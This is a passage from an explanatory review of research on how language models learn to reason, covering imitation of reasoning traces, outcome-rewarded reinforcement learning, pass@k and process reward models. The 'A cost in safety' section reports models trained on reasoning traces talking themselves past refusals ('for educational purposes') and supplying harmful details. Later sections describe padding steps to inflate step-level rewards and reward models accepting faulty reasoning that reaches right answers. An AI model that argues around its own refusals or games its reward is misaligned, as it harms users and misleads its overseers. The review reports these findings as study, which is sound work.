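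Wang and colleagues then tested incomplete traces by deleting steps at random from the training data. Models trained on 70% or all of the steps did much better on new problems than models trained on none. Models trained on 30% to 50% of the steps did poorly. Wang and colleagues call this the effect of finer-grained reasoning, although the experiment varied how many steps were missing, not how small each step was.

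A simple formula in the paper suggests why missing steps do so much damage. Suppose that the answer depends on every step and that the model gets each step it has not learned right with probability $1 - \epsilon$. If $l$ steps were missing from training, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - \epsilon)^l.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and five missing steps, the probability of success is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the model can neither recover from a mistake nor find another route. Real models sometimes do both, so the formula probably underestimates this probability.

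Training on complete traces can still fail if their layout is poor. The equation traces repeat the relevant variables and equations just before each step that uses them. Without these reminders, accuracy on new problems fell from about 95% to 13% in one test and to 56% in the other. The reminders add no information, but they save the model from searching far back in the text for the right numbers.

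The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers have found accuracy to be highest with reasoning traces of medium length. The best length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models, perhaps because a strong model can do several small steps at once.

### Harder problems than those in training

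Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used a stricter test, with problems harder than any in training. In one task, the model has to make 24 from the numbers on four playing cards, using each card once. After training on answers, which here are formulas such as 3 × 8 × 1 × 1 = 24, a small Qwen model solved 61% of familiar problems, 2% of problems with at least one number larger than any in training, and none with five cards. After training on written-out reasoning, it solved 95% of familiar problems, 80% of those with larger numbers, and 26% of those with five cards.

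Training on traces helped less with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The models trained on a small grid with one box. On puzzles with two boxes, the Qwen model trained on answers solved 35% and the one trained on traces solved 57%. On a larger grid with one box, the answer-trained model solved more, 64% against 53%. A second box requires more planning, while a larger grid with one box may mostly require more of the same moves.

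Lin and colleagues also found that some failures of answer-trained models have little to do with reasoning. When the instructions gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, the models trained on answers solved no puzzles because they kept writing "up" and "down". When the researchers marked the replies by the old names, the Qwen model solved 93%. The names had never changed in training, so the model had learned to ignore that part of the instructions.

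Varying the names of the moves during training fixed this problem. The Qwen model then solved 84% to 92% of the renamed puzzles without any training on written-out reasoning. Similar variety in the card game barely helped with harder problems, where accuracy stayed at 3% or below. A developer who trains on answers can therefore fix a failure to follow new instructions by varying the prompts, but fixing a failure on harder problems seems to require training on reasoning.

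Lin and colleagues took the traces in this experiment from a larger Qwen model, which they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and kept only its correct attempts. So although the students learned by imitation, some of what they imitated had been discovered through reinforcement learning.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In all these experiments, the new problems were variants of the training task. Ren, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026) asked whether training on mathematical reasoning traces also improves a model's performance in programming and science. Such improvement would be closer to far transfer.

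They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with pretraining but no later training in following instructions. A larger Qwen model wrote solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. Each solution had a long passage of thinking, in which the larger model tried ideas, dropped some of them and checked its work, followed by a tidy step-by-step summary and the answer. They trained the base model on four sets of data:

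- Full traces, with the thinking and the summary.
- The same solutions with the thinking removed.
- Solutions written by people to the same problems, often short and sometimes missing steps.
- Long traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

Countdown needs trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge. To make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, a player might try 25 + 7 + 3 = 35, which is too small, then 25 × 3 − 7 = 68, which is too large, and then find 25 + 7 × 3 = 46.

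The table gives some of the results as percentages. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for strong school students. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

| Training data | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.1 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
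| Full traces | 63.3 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Thinking removed | 48.3 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Solutions by people | 38.4 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 53.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training on full mathematics traces raised the science score by 19 points, although the training data contained no science. When the thinking was removed from the traces, the gain was only 4 points. The data without the thinking still contained step-by-step summaries, so this result compares finished arguments with records of how they were reached, not bare answers with reasoning. Training on the records helped far more on hard problems. Training on the finished arguments gave better results on following instructions, where long deliberation is less important.

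More surprisingly, training on traces from Countdown, a number game, raised the science score by 9 points, more than training on tidy solutions to 20,000 varied mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures, such as going back after a dead end and checking a result, that it could use in other subjects. Two other models did better with the tidy solutions. On the same science questions, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 45.1% after the tidy solutions and 41.6% after Countdown, and InternLM2.5-20B, from another family, scored 35.7% and 25.3%. All three models improved on their starting science scores after Countdown, but the two Qwen models gained more in mathematics than InternLM did. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough knowledge of a subject before general procedures help, much as Willingham argued about critical thinking in people.

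### Stopping too early

Earlier researchers had found that training models to imitate mathematical reasoning traces did little to improve them at other subjects, or even made them worse. They often cited this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues got the same result after one pass through the training data. Over eight passes, however, performance on several other subjects fell at first, then rose above the base model's.

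Early in training, the models wrote very long replies that drifted between unproductive ideas. Later, the replies became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking. The models seem to have learned to write long replies before they learned to use the length well.

For the same amount of training, repeating a small set of examples worked better than going through a larger set once. The model scored 59.9% on the science questions after eight passes through 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Very aggressive training eventually made the model worse at everything, including mathematics.

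Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same reasoning traces. The largest improved broadly, and the two middle ones improved less. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. It never got past the early stage and kept writing long replies, so it had copied the length of the traces but not the reasoning that made the length useful.

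### A cost in safety

Ren and colleagues also tested three models with a standard set of harmful requests. Harmful replies became much more common after training on full traces, but increased much less after training on the same solutions without the thinking. Since the problems and final solutions were identical, the thinking must have caused the difference, even though it was all about mathematics.

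The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on full traces, a model might begin with a warning, reason that the request could be "for educational purposes", and then supply the harmful details. An automatic search found such phrases in 6.3% of the base model's replies, 31.0% of replies after training without the thinking, and 67.3% after training with it.

Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be transfer too. In the traces, the writer keeps looking for a way around each obstacle. In mathematics the obstacle is a failed approach, but with a harmful request it is the model's own inclination to refuse. If this is right, the model has learned to persist without learning when to stop, and more traces of the same kind will not teach it that. In Siegel's terms, the model has become better at finding reasons but not at judging whether they are good.

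### Whether models learn the reasoning or only its form

One could object to the Countdown result that if traces about a number game improve answers in science, the content of a trace hardly matters, and the model learns only to write at length, make several attempts and do some checking. Experiments with faulty traces support this objection. Yu and colleagues report a finding by Chandra and colleagues that traces paraphrased by a language model can be better training data than traces made by hand, even when the paraphrases contain errors. Millière and Buckner mention experiments in which models did better even after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. If the quality of the reasons makes no difference, it is hard to describe such training as teaching a model to reason.

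But Chandra and colleagues changed the wording of the traces as well as their correctness. Their paper's title, which includes the phrase "When distribution matters more than correctness", suggests that the paraphrases worked because they resembled text a model would write itself. A model has less to learn from such text before it can follow the argument, and a few errors may do little harm if most of the steps are sound. The result would then show that familiar wording helps, and sound reasoning could still matter too.

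Ren and colleagues found that training on solutions written by people lowered the science score to 38.4%, while training on tidy solutions to the same problems raised it to 48.3%. They attribute this to the poor quality of the human solutions. But the tidy solutions came from a Qwen model closely related to the one being trained, which may simply have made them easier to imitate.

Comparing the full mathematics traces with the Countdown traces gives a better reply. The same model wrote both in the same exploratory style, so their form was similar. Training on the mathematics traces led to scores 10 points higher in science and 24 points higher on the competition problems. Form therefore cannot explain the whole gain, although the two sets may also have differed in other ways, such as the variety of their problems.

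Countdown traces have nothing to do with science, but they also contain more than empty form. They involve trying an idea, noticing that it fails and going back, which is a real method of solving problems and works in science too. The smallest Qwen model picked up only the surface form, so it wrote long replies but barely improved.

Wang and colleagues deleted some steps from the reasoning they trained models on and kept the wording and layout of the rest. The models did much worse on new problems, which is further evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. In those tasks, each line uses results from earlier lines, so a model that has not learned one line lacks a result it needs for the next.

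These results may be consistent if traces serve different purposes in different models. The small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had no other source for the method, so they didn't learn steps that the traces left out. A large pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. Traces may mainly prompt it to use what it has learned and to reason at greater length before answering, in which case an occasional wrong step would do little harm. Ren and colleagues checked only the final answers of their mathematics traces, so some of the 20,000 probably reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, but the model trained on them still improved in every subject.

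## What a model learns when only its final answers are rewarded

When a developer rewards only final answers, the model has to find its own reasoning. It isn't obvious that this works, since lucky and roundabout attempts earn the same reward as sound ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows, for one simple task, when training teaches the model a sound procedure and when it teaches it nothing.

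### Following a chain

The task uses two separate chains of points. The model receives the links of both chains in a jumbled order, followed by a starting point, and has to output the last point of the starting point's chain. For example, the links might be C→D, Q→R, A→B, P→Q, B→C and R→S, with A as the starting point. The chain from A runs through B and C to D, so the answer is D.

The model writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the end of either chain, here D or S. Its reward is 1 for D and 0 for S, and nothing else affects it.

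Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a transformer with any fixed number of layers fails a certain share of the time on some version of this puzzle if it must answer directly. If it can write down intermediate points, a single layer is enough. The model finds the link that leaves the current point, writes where that link goes, and repeats.

Other procedures also earn nearly the full reward. A model could move back and forth along the right chain, stepping backwards most of the time, and still reach D. The reward does not depend on the length of the attempt, so a developer could not tell from the scores alone which procedure the model had learned.

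Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to the direct route, provided that enough of the training puzzles are easy. The probability of a forward step gets as close to 1 as one likes, even on puzzles harder than any in training. If the chains have $n$ points, a share $c$ of the puzzles is easy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable chance of a wrong step, the training time needed is at most proportional to

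$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The reason is the same averaging that favours 2 × 3 over 2 + 3 in the mask problem. At each point, the model can step forward, step backward or switch to the other chain. Forward steps lead to the right end more often than switches do, so they earn more reward over many attempts.

The proof assumes that, after pretraining, the model already steps forward somewhat more often than backward. Rewarding correct final answers then strengthens this tendency until the model steps forward reliably.

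### Why the easy problems matter

Averaging works only if a good step makes a noticeable difference to the result. The proof divides attempts by whether the model ever makes a long jump, meaning a move that changes its distance from the end of a chain by two or more points. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the chance of at least one long jump and $S$ is the chance of success without one, then

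$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - h)\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

Suppose an untrained model steps forward half the time and otherwise makes a long jump, which gives the right answer half the time. If it starts one step from the end, it is right 0.5 + 0.25 = 75% of the time. If it learns to step forward 60% of the time, its success rate rises to 80%, which is easy to detect. But if it starts twenty steps from the end, the same improvement raises its success rate from 50.00005% to about 50.002%.

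The model is often rewarded on the long puzzles because half of its attempts reach the right answer. But nearly all of those correct attempts are lucky, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. This differs from the failure in GRPO, where the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it is wrong.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training puzzle starts far from the end of the chain, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length. Puzzles that start near the end solve this problem because a forward step is the same operation everywhere on the chain, so a model that learns it there can use it anywhere.

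The theorems are about a one-layer network with several simplifications, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. They gave it systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, such as a = 4, b = a + 3 and c = a × b, and asked for the value of one variable. The reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a format requirement. They gave each problem a level based on how much reasoning it needed, and tested every model on problems at level 15.

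| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained without any level-15 problems did far better on them than the model trained only on them. Ran-Milo and colleagues write that learning fails entirely without easy problems, which seems too strong given that the second model scored 52.9%, but the difference is large. Variety alone doesn't explain it, because including easy problems still helped substantially in another experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. Training only on very easy problems did not work.

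They also looked at 100 correct solutions to a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. A language model labelled 98 of them as using the efficient procedure, tracing the chain back from the question and then calculating forward.

A model can therefore learn a procedure from an answer key alone, without written solutions, if it already takes the right steps some of the time and some of the problems are short enough for those steps to affect the score.

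### Does imitation only memorise?

Many researchers went further and concluded that rewarding answers teaches a model general rules, while imitation teaches it to repeat its training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, became the slogan for this view.

The experiments started from a Llama model that can read both text and images and had already received some SFT. They then used the same amount of compute for either more SFT or reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. One task was a card game in which the player makes 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through real city streets. The model chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training, and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

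The table gives the percentage of card games won and the percentage of correct moves in navigation, all under the new rules.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In the card game, RL improved the model's performance slightly, but SFT made it much worse. RL did better when the task's appearance changed but its rules stayed the same. After training on routes in New York, the model's success on routes in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

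RL depended on SFT in these experiments. Without the initial SFT, the model's replies in the card game rambled too much for the program to score, and RL did not improve the model. RL also failed to rescue a model that had already received too much SFT.

The RL-trained model also had several tries at each game, with comments from a checking program after each one. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one try, performance under the new rules improved by about half a percentage point, compared with 6 points with ten tries. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

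Lin and colleagues attributed much of the collapse to the rules never changing in training. Their Sokoban experiment showed that a model can learn to ignore an instruction that is always the same. They also used Chu and colleagues' card-game data, which contain formulas but no reasoning. The original comparison was therefore between copying answers and being free to reason towards them.

When Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on written-out reasoning under varied rules, it won 89% of the games in which the picture cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. The same model won 80% after RL, and 6% after imitating answers under a fixed rule. RL still did better than imitation in one of the hardest tests, where a Llama model won 37% of five-card games after RL and 23% after imitation. But the RL in these experiments was not always effective, since the Llama model trained with it solved only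 43% of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave imitation a better chance by supplying full reasoning traces. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT and the other with RL. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. They then tested both models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Each score in the table is an average over four tests.

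| Type of test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved reasoning outside mathematics, and SFT was slightly ahead on the planning test. The main difference is in following instructions (last row), where SFT lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3 and RL left it about the same. So the SFT-trained model transferred some of what it had learned, but it also lost abilities it already had.

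Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model less than SFT did. After RL, the words whose ranking changed most in mathematical answers were logical ones such as "But" and "So". After SFT, the ranking of all kinds of words changed, including many unrelated to the task. This makes sense if RL mostly changes how often a model writes things it would already write, while SFT pulls every word towards another model's style.

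The losses may be partly due to ending training too early. Ren and colleagues saw performance in other subjects fall and then recover as imitation training continued.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models and found that the RL-trained ones consistently transferred better. They measured transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. This index can be misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. One of their SFT models scored 741.5 on the index for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, although the RL model had the higher average score on those tasks.

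### Giving imitation as many attempts

Comparisons like this one use the same problems for both methods but not the same number of solutions. Hou and colleagues pointed out that their model wrote eight attempts at each problem during RL training, while a model in SFT usually sees one solution. They tested whether SFT would do as well if it had as many solutions to learn from.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. RL raised its average score in mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average on the twelve sets of tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but fell short on the other tasks. Solutions from the RL-trained model worked better than solutions from a larger Qwen model. Hou and colleagues then changed the number of solutions in three ways:

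- With one solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL (about 10,000 in all), performance outside mathematics improved, although there were fewer examples than before.
- With as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced (about 39,000), SFT came close to RL.
- With as many attempts as in RL, right or wrong (about 138,000), SFT matched RL.

About 98,000 of the attempts in the largest set had wrong answers, but imitating them still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain correct intermediate steps, which a model can learn from even if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

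SFT did better than RL when 90% of the solutions in the largest set came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen model. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture only about matched RL, scoring 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

To explain why more solutions helped, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138. A few were common and most were rare. In larger training sets, more of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times, the cutoff for counting a method. Models trained on those sets used rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics, and answered more questions correctly with them.

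A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows how this could favour RL. Each training question can be solved correctly by several methods, but most of the example solutions use the same one. SFT teaches that method well and the others badly, so the trained language model fails on new questions where only a rare method works. RL teaches all the methods equally, because it rewards any method that reaches the right answer. Rewarding answers regardless of method can also reinforce lucky ones, but in this setting it is an advantage.

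This explanation is plausible, but larger sets of solutions contain more solutions of every kind, so the experiment can't show that the rare methods were responsible. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images, attributes RL's advantage partly to how training data is selected. RL learns mainly from problems of medium difficulty, which fits the finding that SFT transferred better when its training data excluded the problems RL could not solve.

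Part of the transfer that Hou and colleagues measured may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2, about as well as guessing. The RL-trained model scored 45.7, and the model that imitated single solutions from the larger Qwen model scored 1.1. A score so far below guessing suggests the imitating model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL gained outside mathematics.

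These results weaken the claim that imitation can only memorise, but they don't show that developers can do without RL. Nine-tenths of the solutions in the best-scoring mixture came from a model already trained with RL. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 39.7 when trained only on the larger model's solutions and 42.1 when trained only on the RL-trained model's. RL seems to have produced good solutions, which models then learned from through SFT.

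### Is the ability new?

RL might teach a model to find solutions it couldn't have written before, or it might make the model more reliable at writing solutions it could already produce.

Researchers often study this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Its pass@1 is its average accuracy with one attempt. Its pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

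$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. The table gives the averages over the two problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 54% | 93% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL has made the model four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model does better when both get ten or more attempts. The base model rarely solves B on any one attempt, but it is likely to solve it at least once if it can keep trying.

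*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

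The base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that the RL-trained model could solve, and it gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL draws on reasoning the base model already has. By contrast, a model trained to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

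With hundreds of attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and used sound reasoning at least once on 24. The RL-trained model had also solved 25 and used sound reasoning at least once on 23. Luck does not seem to explain the result on these problems, though the sample was small.

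In Hou and colleagues' simplified model, RL learns every correct method equally well, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing. In practice, training makes common methods more common, and a method the language model rarely tries may never earn a reward.

Solving a problem once in 128 attempts helps only someone who can tell which attempt is right. A programmer with good tests can, and so can a developer with an answer key, but a person who asks a model a question usually can't. Making the model more reliable is most of what matters to that person, and Goldman would count it as an improvement in the model's method. The loss of rare solutions matters more when nobody yet knows the answer but a proposed one is easy to check.

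### New combinations of old skills

Several researchers have replied that a combination of familiar steps can be a new ability. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that models learn new skills in RL by combining skills they already have. The models had to predict the results of operations on strings of letters. For example, a model that knew how to reverse a word and how to double one might have to learn to double the reversed word.

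It is hard to prove that a skill is new without knowing exactly what was in the pretraining data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by using a small artificial language of rules for rewriting symbols, so the researchers knew everything the model had seen and could check every step it wrote. After RL with a reward for the final answer alone, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on correct solutions helped only at first.

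The puzzle about chains suggests how both sides could be right. A model that steps forward half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of walking twenty steps without a mistake. After RL, it can do so almost every time. The base model could already take each step, but in practice it could not complete the whole walk.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked for this kind of reuse in the number game Countdown. They drew each solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as branches. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and produce tree shapes they had not seen. The models first learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c + d), which combine two short calculations. They continued to struggle with calculations nested to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Pass@k would not show these differences because it measures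 only whether at least one attempt succeeded.

Models trained with RL on separate skills do not always learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they often scored above 69% on each, but they almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found much better transfer in programming. After RL, a small Qwen model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had met separately, such as a box that both rotates and moves, up from almost none. The paper suggests that these programs are easier to combine because the model can join existing parts without inventing a new line of reasoning.

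A model may need some experience of combining skills before RL can improve how it combines them. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems, in which each result feeds into the next. If the initial SFT included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it included only single problems, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve every part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The disagreement may be about how often a model must find a successful combination by chance before RL can reinforce it.

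Both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* found that success stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different method. Longer training may help with some of these problems. NVIDIA's *ProRL* reports that prolonged RL produced strategies the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, though NVIDIA later wrote that this approach also plateaued. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the RL training they examined than about a limit on RL in general.

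Developers can also encourage models to combine skills by changing the training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one appears in the other. For example, the mask problem could be extended to include working out how many packs of four masks the man needs for his two days. A small model trained on such pairs solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training only on the separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

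A joined problem also makes the final answer more informative. To find that the man needs 3 packs, the model normally has to find first that he needs 12 masks, so rewarding the final answer also indirectly rewards the intermediate one. *Composition-RL* calls this implicit process supervision. The developer gets some of the benefit of checking an intermediate result without grading any steps, although a model that miscounted the masks as 11 and rounded up would still get the full reward.

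## How reasoning steps are graded, and how the grading fails

To catch a mistake that leaves the final answer correct, a developer has to grade the reasoning steps. The grades can come from a person, a statistic about the answers the step leads to, another language model, or a program that checks the step exactly. All four grade some steps incorrectly, and a model trained on the grades learns from those errors too.

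### People who mark the first mistake

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI had people label the steps of solutions that a model had written. In one problem, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The solution begins:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
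5. So 5x = 6x − 14.

One more step gives the answer, 14. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. If line 5 had been 5x = 6x − 7, the labeller would have marked it negative and stopped there.

Stopping at the first mistake saves work and avoids having to decide how to grade later steps that follow correctly from it. If a solution mistakenly reaches 5x = 6x − 7, for example, the next line, x = 7, is false but correctly reasoned. Lightman and colleagues left such lines unlabelled, while the annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) marked everything after the first significant error as incorrect. *AutoPRM* takes its definition of a significant error from Uesato and colleagues, and it covers both incorrect reasoning and any step that the solver would have to revise before reaching the right solution.

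Human labels are expensive. OpenAI collected more than a million and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test. To get more out of each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite wrong answers. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, a similar strategy was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

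A correct step can also be useless. Early in the project, labellers judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made almost no progress. Yet when the researchers combined the step scores into one score for the whole solution, the best method counted neutral steps as positive.

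The combined score also depends on how many steps the solution is divided into. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77, and the same argument split into ten steps scores 0.60. Adding the scores can instead reward padding. In the version of GRPO that sums the scores of later steps, an extra step that scores above average raises the credit of every step before it. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes using the lowest step score, which padding cannot raise.

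### Scoring a step by where it leads

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with an answer key. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut a solution off after the step, have a model finish it eight times, and compare the eight final answers with the key. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), which treats the resulting labels as noisy, gives the two usual ways of calculating them. If $K$ continuations end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, then

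$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*].$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) illustrates the procedure with a model computing 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The model wrote that 3x = 153,770, which is 100 too low. It then correctly calculated 2y as 181,436 and added the two numbers to get 335,206. To score the first step, a second model finishes the solution ten times from there. If all ten continuations build on 153,770, the step scores 0, as it should. But if one recalculates 3x and reaches the right total, the hard label for the wrong step is "correct". The correct calculation of 2y is likely to score 0 because it comes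 after the mistake.

If the model repairs a certain mistake in 10% of its continuations, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so the mistake will usually get the hard label "correct". On a hard problem, the model might succeed from a sound step only 5% of the time. The chance that all eight continuations fail is then $0.95^8$, or 66%, so the sound step will usually get the label "incorrect".

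A continuation score is therefore an indirect outcome label. Like an outcome-supervised reward model's judgement partway through a solution, it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting success in this way from judging whether the current step is correct. A reliabilist like Goldman might accept the prediction as a measure of good reasoning, but Siegel would want the step itself judged for correctness.

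Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, trained reward models on step labels from three sources and tested whether these reward models could find the first wrong step in a solution. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the reward model found that step and the percentage of sound solutions that it accepted. The last column combines the two percentages into one score, averaged over four sets of problems.

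| Source of labels | GSM8K: mistakes found | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted | Olympiad problems: mistakes found | Olympiad problems: sound solutions accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| People | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

Continuation labels worked best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad problems, where the reward model rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. One would expect this if the model writing the continuations often fails on hard problems even after a good start. Human labels gave the best overall result with less than a third as many solutions, although they covered only problems from MATH.

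Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on where the mistake was, which left about 40%. Training on these worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) had people review 450 step labels for models that write software tests, and they corrected 46. Continuation labels seem to be much less accurate than these on difficult mathematics.

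They also take a lot of computing. Zhang and colleagues built one set of 3 million examples with eight continuations per step. If the solutions had ten steps each, that would be 240 million continuations. OmegaPRM, a successor to *Math-Shepherd*, saves some of this work by binary search, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains. It tests the middle of a flawed solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first mistake, and so on. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16, but one misleading test can send the search into the wrong half.

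The usual way of evaluating reward models hid these weaknesses. Researchers had a reward model choose the best of eight solutions and then checked only the final answer, so the model wasn't penalized for choosing a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The reward model trained on human labels was better at finding mistakes, but it scored 64.9% on this test, while the one trained on continuations scored 65.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than either, at 66.2%.

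### Language models that read the steps

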